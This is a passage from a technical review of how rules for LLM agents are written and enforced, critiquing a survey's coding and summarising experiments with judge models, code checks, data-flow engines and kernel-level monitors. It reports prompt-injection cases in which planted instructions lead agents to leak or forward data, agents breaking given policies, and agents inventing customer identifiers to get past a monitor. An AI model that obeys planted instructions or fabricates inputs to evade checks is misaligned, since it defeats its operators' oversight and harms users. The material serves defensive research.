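If someone assigned three self-compliance labels at random to the 35 rows, the chance that all three would land on the five end-user rows would be 5/35 × 4/34 × 3/33, or about 1 in 650. This does not make the result highly significant, because the calculation assumes that the rows are 35 independent draws from some larger population, and they are not.

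Wang and colleagues chose well-known products and papers that fit their definition, so the rows don't represent agents in general. The rows also aren't independent. Two of the three self-compliance rows concern the rules files of one editor, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling language models, appears once as a paper and once as a plugin. Claude Code is both an example of the pattern and an exception to it. The coders may also have guessed the rules' author from their form, since a plain-language file looks meant for users and a policy language looks meant for experts. Part of the association between author and form would then come from those guesses.

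The phrase "end user" is also a problem because all five end-user rows come from tools for programmers. The person who writes Claude Code's instruction file can probably also write a hook in JavaScript, although the survey assigns hooks to developers. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about office workers who have never programmed. They may well be worse off than the survey's end users, but it has no data to test this.

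### The tie depends on prose

The same rows suggest a different explanation for the association. Four of them have prose rules: the three self-compliance rows and LLMZ+, a research system in which a guard model reads the rules.

| Author and form | Self-compliance | Judge model | Hook, engine or operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user, prose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other author, prose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
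| End user, another form | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other author, another form | 0 | 4 | 25 |

In every row where the rule is written in prose, a language model applies it, whoever wrote it, as we would expect from theory. When end users fill in a list or set a flag instead, ordinary software applies their rule. Self-compliance correlates more strongly with rules written in prose (phi = 0.85) than with rules written by end users (phi = 0.75).

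The counts are very small, and only two rows cover end users who avoid prose. But if form is what matters, end users can get reliable enforcement without becoming programmers, as long as they have something other than a blank text file to start from. Wang and colleagues propose a library of ready-made templates, such as "network requests to approved domains only". The user selects and completes a template, and a deterministic engine enforces it.

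Users already set many rules of this kind, but the survey classifies most of them under other categories. Claude Code users can decide which actions the agent may take, must ask about, or may not take. Copilot CLI users mark directories as trusted, and users of the plugin mcp-guardian can edit the policy file it reads. All three are policies in the sense used here, and ordinary software applies them, but the survey counts them as runtime approval or scope configuration, so they have no rows of their own among the 35. Adding just these three would lower phi from 0.75 to 0.57.

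The survey's main argument is also in tension with its conclusion about end users. To show why people should state their intentions directly, Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who permits reading only inside a project folder. They point out that software can check this rule in constant time with no ambiguity. The example therefore describes an end user who already has an easy way to start writing enforceable rules.

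### Who writes rules that change

Timing is even more closely tied to authorship, although the survey emphasizes this less. Language models write all four dynamic policies and none of the others, so phi is 1. The likely reason is that no security expert has time to write a policy for every task.

The reverse inference, that a policy is dynamic because a language model wrote it, is less secure, since a rule drafted by a model can stay unchanged for a year. The survey mentions that a language model can generate AgentSpec rules and that AgentBound, a permission system for agent tools, can infer permissions from source code. It classifies both as static policies written by developers or administrators. If the coders had counted these drafts as automatically written, the perfect match between automatic authorship and dynamic policies would have disappeared.

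Four of the five end-user rows are session policies, again going by the plugin's table entry, and none of the other 30 rows is (phi = 0.88). Wang and colleagues call Claude Code's instruction file a session policy because the agent receives it at the start of a session, and they call its blocklist static. This coding is doubtful, because a user may leave the instructions unchanged for months and edit the blocklist every day. If both count as settings that a user can change between sessions, the difference disappears.

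### What the coding errors change

The most consequential error concerns Conseca, a research system that writes a policy for each task. Wang and colleagues classify it as relying on a judge model, but *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) states that its enforcement is deterministic. A language model writes the policy, and ordinary code then checks each proposed action against it. Wang and colleagues therefore confuse what writes the rules with what applies them, the two things their survey set out to separate.

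The survey is also inconsistent about DRIFT, which derives rules from the user's query. It lists DRIFT among the deterministic engines in one paragraph, but later claims that all four papers with non-static policies rely on judge models or learned policies.

Neither error affects the result for end users, because neither system has an end user as its coded author or relies on self-compliance. But correcting both errors invalidates the survey's claim about timing. With Conseca reclassified under deterministic engines and DRIFT kept there, two of the four dynamic policies have deterministic enforcement. A designer who wants a new policy for each task therefore doesn't have to accept a language model as the judge of every action.

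Several of the survey's totals are wrong by one or two. It gives a total of 9 papers for developers and administrators but lists 8, and a total of 7 for deterministic engines but lists 8. Its totals for static and dynamic policies add up to 12 papers instead of 13, and those for granularity add up to 16. The lists of examples add up to 13 for each of these choices except enforcement, where they add up to 14 because AgentGuardian is listed twice. Counting from the lists therefore avoids most of these errors, and it doesn't change the order of the common values.

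The gap in the self-compliance list is more serious, because the two examples without a row, skill instructions and Devin's planning instructions, could strengthen or weaken the main association. The survey doesn't specify who writes either one. Adding both as rows raises phi to 0.82 if end users write them and lowers it to 0.54 if developers do.

The 14 production rows cover only 11 products, because Claude Code has three rows and Cursor has two. But Wang and colleagues report that 14 of 21 systems, or 67 per cent, have written policies. Counting each product once gives 11 of 21, or 52 per cent, and including Devin gives 12. Written policies are still common, but the reported 14 isn't comparable with the 16 products that have scope limits, because the survey counts each of those products once.

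### A review of formal methods

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. They followed PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. They searched six databases in late May 2026 and found 71 distinct records, then excluded 24 based on title and abstract and another 9 after reading the full text.

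A single reviewer made these decisions. As a check, three of the authors repeated the search in September and screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But the new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies, along with 11 relevant ones that the review had missed. Ten of those 11 had been available at the time of the first search. All three raters also judged three of the included studies to be out of scope. Dantas and colleagues report all this openly, and it shows that careful coding can't make up for a search that returns different studies when repeated.

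The overlap with the UCLA survey is just as small. Of the 13 policy papers in that survey, only AgentSpec is among the 38 studies. AGrail, another of the 13, is among the 11 the review missed. The two teams had different scopes, but they searched closely related literature within a couple of months of each other. A combination absent from one sample may well appear in the other.

Dantas and colleagues classify each study by its stage (specification, verification or enforcement), by when the check happens, and by the formal method behind it. Like the UCLA team, they call their dimensions "orthogonal", but they note that the three correlate in practice. Part of that correlation comes from the definitions. A system that watches an agent and only reports violations counts as verification, while one that steps in counts as enforcement. Seven of the ten enforcement entries therefore work during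 the run, and none of the 15 verification entries does. A designer can learn very little about agents from this difference, because it reflects how the studies were classified.

Temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events such as "authenticate before reading data", can be used for checks before or during a run. Excluding studies that only translate sentences into temporal logic, five use it to check a plan before the run and three use it while the agent acts. All four studies based on mathematical proof are coded as working before the run, but one of them, VeriGuard, proves properties of a policy in advance and then uses that policy as a monitor during the run.

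Timing in the UCLA scheme means when the policy becomes fixed, which can differ from when an agent is checked against it. For example, a monitor can apply a ten-year-old rule during the run. The review therefore can't confirm or refute the ties between timing and the other choices. It does show that checking in advance requires a finite workflow specified beforehand, and an agent that decides each step after seeing the last result has no complete plan to check.

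### Can translation break the tie?

If end users get weak enforcement because they write their rules in prose, a reliable translator from prose into a formal language would give them stronger enforcement. The review collects some evidence that translation is not yet reliable. On Planetarium, a benchmark for turning descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language, GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1 per cent of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8 per cent. The best model with special training reached 34.2 per cent.

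These figures are a poor guide to policies for agents, because a planning problem describes objects, a starting point and a goal rather than a rule about, say, who may receive an e-mail. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Results for temporal logic are more encouraging. NL2Spec got 86.11 per cent of translations right when a person resolved ambiguities, compared with 44.4 per cent without that help. Dantas and colleagues warn against comparing the two benchmarks, but the gain within NL2Spec is large. Ordinary users may not be able to give the same help.

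The review also gives a reason not to rank enforcement methods by reliability alone. In one study of simulated customer service, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented customer identifiers to get past the checks, and kept inventing new ones when the monitor rejected them. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

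Dantas and colleagues give this finding the lowest rating on GRADE, a scale from medicine for the certainty of evidence. They give seven of their nine main claims that rating, including the one about planning translations. Their grading is also lenient, because they start each claim at the top of the scale, while under GRADE's guidelines, observational studies start lower.

The review's classification doesn't record who writes the rules, so the review has no counts on authorship. It does assert that formal languages require expert knowledge and that there are far too few experts for all the places where people use agents. The UCLA survey agrees, but this is an opinion shared by two teams rather than a measured result. One of the 38 studies suggests otherwise. In a trial with 12 people, a tool called VeriPlan used formal checking to improve the plans that end users made.

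The review also includes a combination that is missing from the UCLA table. Developers who control the model itself, and so are about as privileged as rule writers can be, write rules in prose and depend on the model to comply, just as a user with a text file does. In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, researchers wrote a list of principles and trained a model to follow them. No separate software checks the result, and nobody can prove that the model complies with any given principle. OpenAI's Model Spec takes much the same approach.

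## Experiments on how rules are enforced

Experiments from 2026 show how often recent models break written rules that nothing enforces. They also test what happens when something else checks each action first, such as a second model, a few lines of code, a rule engine or the operating system.

### Written rules alone

Self-compliance produces no verdicts to count, so the best recent figures come from experiments that added a checker to agents with written rules and counted how often it blocked a call. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent receives hundreds of lines of written policy on matters such as bookings and refunds, and a second model plays the customer. Their rule engine, FORGE, checked the agents' tool calls against a formal version of the same policy. Each model attempted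 each task four times. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of 150 airline task–model pairs (22 per cent) and in 72 of 342 retail pairs (21 per cent).

The rate per run is lower unless all four runs in each of the 33 airline pairs contained a blocked call, which would make it 22 per cent. If only one run in each pair did, it would be 5.5 per cent. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), four small checks rejected at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs on the airline tasks, or 17 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, the figure was 83 of 250.

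These counts include some mistaken blocks and miss violations of rules that nobody formalised. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, frontier models from the past year regularly attempted actions that the checkers flagged as forbidden in ordinary customer service tasks, even though the models had been given the policy.

### A second model as judge

In the simplest version, a judge model outputs "allow" or "block" for each proposed call. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a more structured gate called JevAct, which combines a judge with ordinary code.

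Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy into yes/no questions for each tool that changes something, a formula that combines the answers, and short programs for facts that the tool records settle, such as dates and amounts. When the agent proposes a change, the gate works in three steps:

1. The program looks for violations in the tool records.
2. The judge, a model called Kev-27B, answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. It produces a probability for each answer instead of text, and an answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or less.
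3. The gate flags the call if the program found a violation or the answers don't satisfy the formula.

The gate returns a flagged call to the agent with the reasons. After two revisions, it lets the next proposal through without checking it. The gate can therefore delay a forbidden call but can't stop a persistent agent from making one, so it is not a reference monitor.

When the agent tries to give up and transfer the customer to a person, the judge runs a separate check for required troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't tried. A rule against transferring before these steps is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it.

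With the gate, the share of telecom support tasks that an agent completed in all three of its runs rose for all eight agents tested, by 16.9 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent without the gate, went from 74.6 to 82.5 per cent. In airline support, four of six agents improved and two got worse. The transfer check was off for the airline tasks because in trials it had flagged 26 per cent of transfers in otherwise successful runs.

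Two controls make these gains harder to interpret. In the first, a different model played the customer, and the telecom improvement disappeared (a change of −1.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −7.9 to +4.4). The second sent every proposed change back to the agent once, without judging it. Under this control, the share of airline tasks that GPT-4.1 completed in all three runs rose only from 26 to 28 per cent, compared with 40 under the full gate. For gpt-oss-120b, the share rose from 32 to 42 per cent, as much as it did under the gate. So some agents benefit from a second attempt even when the first hasn't been judged.

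A smaller test measured the judge and the code separately. GPT-4.1 completed 50 per cent of the airline tasks with no gate, 57 per cent with the judge's questions alone, 68 per cent with the code alone and 72 per cent with both. Most of the benefit apparently came from the code. Each configuration had only one run per task, and each task counts for two percentage points, so the difference between the code alone and both together may be noise.

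The choice of judge mattered less. Across seven judges, GPT-4.1's average success ranged from 63 to 72 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent without a gate. Kev-27B cost an estimated 0.17 cents per task, and the two commercial language models cost 1.6 and 2.3 cents.

### Small checks in the harness

The four checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote for the τ²-bench airline work like hooks. Each is a function:

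gate(tool, arguments, database) → allow or reject

The function compares the proposed tool call with the airline's records, without using a model or changing anything. If it rejects the call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. If the function crashes, the call goes ahead, whereas Fatmi's monitor sends nothing when it fails.

The airline's tools enforce very little. For example, `cancel_reservation` checks only that the booking exists before cancelling it, because the fare rules appear only in the agent's instructions. In 78 per cent of failed runs, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, so the conversation would have looked successful to the operator.

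With the four checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs per condition. In a repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition, it rose from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The agent also became more consistent, with its estimated chance of completing a task five times in a row rising from 8 to 26 per cent. Of the 31 extra successes in the first experiment, 25 came from the 26 tasks in which a check rejected something.

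Success rose along with compliance because a run on this benchmark succeeds only if the database ends up as a compliant agent would have left it. A forbidden cancellation usually makes the run fail, but if a check blocks it, the agent can still refuse the request or find a permitted alternative. Compliance and success are therefore largely the same measurement here. The result doesn't show that checks would raise success in a job where breaking a rule gets the user what they asked for.

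The gain from adding checks also depends on the tools allowing actions that the rules forbid. In τ²-bench's retail shop, the tools already refuse most forbidden changes, and adding checks lowered the success rate from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent. The difference is within the noise, and Reddy and colleagues trace most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries. They conclude that developers should skip such checks when the tool already enforces the rule, or build the rule into the tool.

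They also examined every rejection by comparing it with a reference solution. A rejection was wrongful if the reference solution made the same call.

| Check | Rejections | Wrongful | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Has the agent read the record it is changing? | 90 | 20 | +3 |
| Does the baggage change fit the allowance? | 42 | 40 | +3 |
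| Does the call change the number of passengers? | 9 | 0 | +4 |
| Basic economy rules (left out of the final set) | 18 | 3 | +6 |

A deterministic check can be consistently wrong. The baggage rule, for example, was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation check. All of its rejections were correct, but removing it from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 12 points.

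GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, although the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the experiment was not repeated. Agents don't always recover after an action is blocked. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times. The customer-service study in the review of formal methods, where a monitor blocked most violations but agents rarely finished the task, may be an extreme case of the same problem.

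### A language for triggers, tests and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a policy language for checks at such hooks. The office rule from the first section could look like this in AgentSpec:

```
rule @outside_email
trigger send_email
check
    !recipient_in_company
    !named_by_user
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. It can be an action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The lines under `check` are tests that a developer or a language model writes in Python, and the rule applies only if all of them hold. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, make the agent's model re-examine its plan, or carry out a preset action. Only the tests are sure to be deterministic. If the response is re-examination, the decision goes back to the model, so the rule only serves to remind it at the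 relevant moment.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent. The first agent was given 750 instructions to write and run risky code, in 25 categories. It tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 per cent. The paper's figure of "over 90%" matches these counts only if two categories are left out, in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw being tested. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

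The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The third agent, a self-driving system, obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the tests took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the code agent.

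These results are probably optimistic, since the researchers wrote the code agent's rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The unprotected agents also had no equivalent rules in their instructions, so the experiment compares having rules with not having them and doesn't show that a hook works better than a prompt.

### Engines that follow data

The checks above mostly examine one call against the current records. FORGE instead uses a graph of how messages, tool calls and results influence one another. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE pauses the action until the graph contains everything that could have influenced it, then evaluates the rules. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it. Otherwise, FORGE allows it if at least one rule permits it, and uses its default if no rule applies.

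Palumbo and colleagues write the rules in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. A simplified rule against leaks is:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, D), tainted(D).
deny(A)    :- sends_outside(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

An event is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends, directly or indirectly, on an event that did. Similar lines define `secret`. The last line blocks a message to the outside if it may carry secret data and untrusted text may have influenced it.

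For a single agent, this graph holds little more detail than a record of what the agent has read, because FORGE assumes that each new message depends on everything in the model's context. The graph is much more useful with several agents, because what one agent reads doesn't restrict another that never received the data. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a system of five GPT-4.1 agents that consult an American drug-label database. The rules allowed an agent to query the database only on behalf of an authorised user and with a supervisor's approval from the agent's current session. Over 15 runs, the agents made 40 unapproved queries without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE. Average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE, mainly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

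In a test with planted instructions, GPT-4.1-mini sent top-secret data to an outsider in all five runs, although its prompt forbade this. With FORGE, it never did so in any of three configurations, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five runs is a very small sample, but the difference is as large as it could be. FORGE's guarantee covers only actions that pass through it, and holds only if the graph includes every relevant influence.

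Shell commands are harder to check because you can't always tell from their text what they will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command first in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It then translates what it observes into 11 types of basic action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks these against the policy. If the policy permits them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

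Tether also attaches labels to files. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits only the first, because copying the inventory passed its "sensitive" label on to the report. When Tether can't determine whether data flowed from one file to another, it passes the label on anyway.

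The policy engine is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other things, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Someone writing a policy can also try to prove facts about it, such as that the agent can never end up holding secret data. The proofs start from the 11 basic actions, so they don't cover the step that translates a real command into those actions. Sistla and colleagues tested that step with randomly generated workflows.

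The evaluation used one shared policy on two benchmarks for programming agents, with 344 malicious and 1,590 benign sequences of actions in total. Tether blocked every malicious sequence that was in scope and wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of benign ones on one benchmark and 5.0 per cent on the other. The scope excludes effects that Tether can't trace in detail, such as changes inside a database, although a policy can forbid those altogether. It also excludes harmful actions that break no rule about data flow, which no engine of this kind could detect.

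### Rules in the kernel

Tether monitors operating-system activity but evaluates its rules outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas ActPlane evaluates its rules inside the kernel. A compiler turns each ActPlane rule into compact tables, and a small program in the Linux kernel checks them whenever a process starts another program, opens or deletes a file, or connects to the network. The kernel program also passes labels along as processes and files affect one another, so it can apply a rule such as "no commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to the code". A rule can block the operation, kill the process or only notify the agent.

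Agents may add rules during a run, but the kernel rejects any that would weaken the rules loaded before the run began. This limits the risk of letting agents write rules, since a hijacked agent can undermine only the restrictions it placed on itself.

*ActPlane* compares five systems on the same 38 rules, which come from the instruction files of real software projects. For each rule, a model generated two sequences of actions that followed the rule and three that broke it. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B then continued from each sequence for up to five steps. A violation counted as resolved only if the system intervened and the agent then complied. A language model scored the results, and the researchers checked a sample.

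| System | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant sequences wrongly disturbed (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls, as in hooks | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data labels at tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The systems did about equally well when a tool call broke the rule directly. ActPlane's lead comes from indirect violations, which happen inside a program started by a permitted tool call and can't be detected by checking tool calls alone. By design, two of the three violations for each rule were indirect. The table therefore shows that tool-call checks miss a real kind of violation, but it doesn't estimate how much ActPlane would help in everyday work, where the share of indirect violations may be different.

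ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9 per cent with 32 rules loaded. A build of the Linux kernel, which puts far more load on the system, took 6.5 per cent longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4 per cent.

### Rules that depend on meaning

Critics object that deterministic checks miss meaning, and the experiments partly support this. JevAct needed a judge to determine from the conversation whether an agent had really tried every troubleshooting step. Tether does not cover harmful actions that look like normal data flow.

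But Sistla and colleagues point out that an attacker's text can influence a judge as well as the agent, so a judge can't provide a guarantee. Judges also disagree with one another. When *ActPlane* repeated its comparison with DeepSeek-Pro V4 in place of Qwen3.6-27B, the judge's results agreed with the earlier ones at a kappa of 0.59, while the fully deterministic systems scored between 0.85 and 0.92. The tested agent and the scorer changed too, which explains why even the deterministic systems fell short of 1, but the judge's much lower figure probably reflects changes in its own verdicts. *Think Before You Act* made a cleaner comparison by giving judges of three sizes the same 609 cases. The middle-sized judge agreed with the largest on 97.0 per cent of them and the smallest on 90.6 per cent.

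A judge can also miss errors that its questions don't cover. JevAct's questions failed to catch 42 of 101 incorrect calls that *Think Before You Act* examined, because the questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request.

The conversation is sometimes an unreliable basis for enforcing a rule. In one airline task, the customer gives a false account of a booking to get a cancellation. Agents handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs when a cancellation check consulted the database, and in at most 1 of 16 without the check. A judge that relied on the customer's account could make the same mistake as the agent.

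This suggests using code for whatever can be settled from the records and a judge only for the rest. JevAct divides the work this way, and its judge, like Sapien's, can't clear a call that the code has flagged.

### Changing only the enforcement

An experiment can show that enforcement matters apart from the other choices only if it keeps the rules and their author the same. Few of these experiments do. The AgentSpec experiments change whether there are rules at all. The comparison in *ActPlane* starts from the same 38 sentences, but a language model translated them separately for each system except the judge, so a poor translation can look like poor enforcement. After the model saw the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to resolve and revised the rules once, the same engine caught 26 of them. That test reused the cases that had prompted the revisions, but it shows how much depended on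 the wording of the rules.

In experiments by Reddy and colleagues, and by Palumbo and colleagues on τ²-bench, every agent has the same written policy, and half of them also face checks that express parts of it in code. FORGE raised average airline success from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent and retail success from 86.3 to 87.4, and average run time rose by less than 10 per cent for every model. The whole airline gain came from the 33 of 150 pairs in which FORGE blocked something. Success rose by 31.1 points in those pairs, which accounts for the overall gain of 6.8 points (31.1 × 33/150). One model, Gemini, didn't benefit, and the share of airline tasks it completed four times out of four fell from 76 to 68 per cent.

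Even these experiments change two things besides enforcement. Turning prose into code makes vague rules precise, and a blocked agent receives an explanation that the other agents never get. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether more forceful prompting would have achieved the same gain. A stricter experiment would also put the formal rules, word for word, into the instructions of the agents without a checker, but none of these experiments does. A correct check stops a forbidden call however the agent reads its instructions, but the experiments don't show how much of the rise in task success comes from enforcement and how much from clarity.

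Two comparisons do isolate a part of enforcement. When JevAct changed only the size of the judge and kept the questions and thresholds the same, larger judges had no consistent advantage. ActPlane was tested with and without explanations, using the same rules and kernel engine. Without explanations, it detected 75 per cent of violations instead of 77, but agents complied after only 31 per cent of detections instead of 98. It also disturbed far fewer compliant sequences, probably because many of ActPlane's rules only notify, and a notification without a message has no effect. Both versions prevent a blocked action, so the explanation accounts for most of the difference in what the agent does next.

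Palumbo and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using the same engine with two sets of rules. They ran GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. One set forbade any consequential action once untrusted text had entered the context. The other checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its target came from.

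| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No rule engine | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, check each action's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |

All three conditions also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results. Both sets of rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but the narrower rules let the agent complete almost twice as many legitimate tasks.

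## Experiments on narrow rules and rules made for each task

Palumbo and colleagues applied both their rule sets to every AgentDojo task. Other researchers write a new policy for each task, because a fixed rule on a tool such as `send_money` either exposes unrelated tasks to theft or blocks legitimate refunds. Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that the more purposes a system serves, the narrower its rules must be. They have a language model write the rules, since experts can't write them for every purpose.

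A policy written for one task is usually narrower than a fixed policy, because it can name a recipient or a file, and is usually written later, after the user has made the request. An experiment that compares it with a crude fixed rule can't show which difference helped. Ablations, in which researchers switch off one part of a system and keep the rest, come closer to showing this.

### Rules written from the request

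Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian described in January 2025, writes its policy before the agent starts. A language model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any information the developer has marked as trusted. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, writes patterns that the arguments must match and gives a human-readable reason. Ordinary code then applies the patterns. If Alice asks for replies to her urgent work e-mails, the policy permits `send_email` only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids `delete_email`. This example also shows how easily a rule becomes too narrow, since the policy would block a reply headed "Re: server down".

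In the prototype, the trusted information includes e-mail addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of e-mails or files. Trusting more information would let the model name one team's address instead of allowing the whole company, but would also give an attacker more places to hide an instruction. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an e-mail address is long enough to hold one. Conseca also cannot write a good policy for a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's e-mail, because the model that writes the policy never reads the e-mail.

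In a test of Conseca, an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, attempted 20 file and e-mail tasks over five trials. It completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The test also included a planted e-mail with an instruction to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to act on urgent e-mails. The fixed policy that forbade only deletion did not block the forwarding.

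These fixed policies are very crude. Every task required a change, so the policy that forbade changes was bound to score zero. A fixed rule that allowed forwarding only to people the user had named might also have stopped the planted request, but Tsai and Bagdasarian didn't test one. The comparison varies both how narrow the rules are and when they are written, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

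### Rules that change during the run

An agent sometimes learns what a request requires only as it works. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) let a language model revise the policy after a tool returns new information. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an e-mail from Alice headed "TODOs for the week".

1. The first policy permits only a search for that e-mail.
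2. The e-mail asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for reading e-mail, looking up Slack details and posting.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes limiting posts to that recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it, it proposes adding `send_email`.

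Progent compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P permits, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the update permits nothing the old policy refused. Progent's rules contain only simple conditions on a tool's arguments, so an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, can look for a counterexample. The third step passes. The second and fourth steps widen the policy, so they need approval. A planted instruction therefore can't widen the policy without approval, but the solver doesn't distinguish the legitimate addition from the malicious one. Both came from an e-mail, and the distinction is left to the person or setting that approves them.

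Progent can also apply fixed policies from an organisation, developer or user before the task's own policy. The task policy decides only the calls that the fixed policies don't cover, so it can't permit a call they forbid, but it also can't block a call they allow.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model can widen the initial policy by itself, while Progent can be set to require a person's approval. DRIFT's planner reads only the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of tools that should complete the task, with a checklist for their arguments. If the agent departs from this plan, a validator classifies the tool as one that only reads, one that changes data, or one that affects third parties. Tools that only read are allowed. For the other two classes, a language model decides whether the call fits the user's request. If it does, DRIFT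 adds the call to the plan, and otherwise it asks the user.

A third component, the isolator, checks tool results before they enter the agent's memory and removes instructions that conflict with the user's request. This can stop attacks that need no tool call, such as a planted instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer.

### Rules prepared in advance and chosen by purpose

A fixed policy can also fit the task if it has a separate branch for each purpose. This is the idea behind CSAgent, which Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, designed for agents that operate computers and phones. During development, a language model lists the likely reasons for using each function and writes rules for each reason, which developers can review. Deleting a file, for instance, has three branches:

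| Purpose | Conditions for deleting |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | the file is in a temporary folder and old enough |
| Remove a particular file | the user mentioned the file and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Tidy up a large collection | the file is a confirmed duplicate or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

When a request arrives, another model selects the relevant purposes from this list and extracts details such as a recipient's name. Ordinary code then checks the conditions before each action. If no purpose fits, CSAgent asks the user or has the agent plan again. CSAgent is close to the theory section's fixed policy F, which treats the user's request as part of the state. A language model still interprets the request, but it chooses from rules that someone could have reviewed rather than writing new ones.

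### A policy that remembers results

Sapien, from October 2026, generates a policy for each task, but it can often avoid rewriting the policy during the run because the rules can refer to earlier results. Here is a simplified policy for a request to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and answer Bob's question:

```
   ( search_emails@inv . forward_email(id: Acme invoice in inv,

to: accounting) )
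|| ( search_emails@bob . reply_email(id: Bob's question in bob) )
```

The full stop means "and then", and the two bars mean the agent may interleave the two branches. The marks `@inv` and `@bob` store the result of a search under a name, so a later test can refer to it. The language also uses a plus sign for choice and an asterisk for repetition. The generator model writes the tests as short Python functions.

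Tiffany and colleagues trace four calls through a policy of this kind. The last row below adds an attempt to follow a planted instruction.

| Proposed call | Verdict | What the engine stores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| search for "Bob" | permit | inv = search 1, or bob = search 1 |
| search for "Acme" | permit | inv = search 1 and bob = search 2, or the reverse |
| forward message 9 to accounting | permit | inv = search 2 and bob = search 1 |
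| reply to message 7 | permit | the same, with both branches finished |
| forward message 7 to a stranger | refuse | no change |

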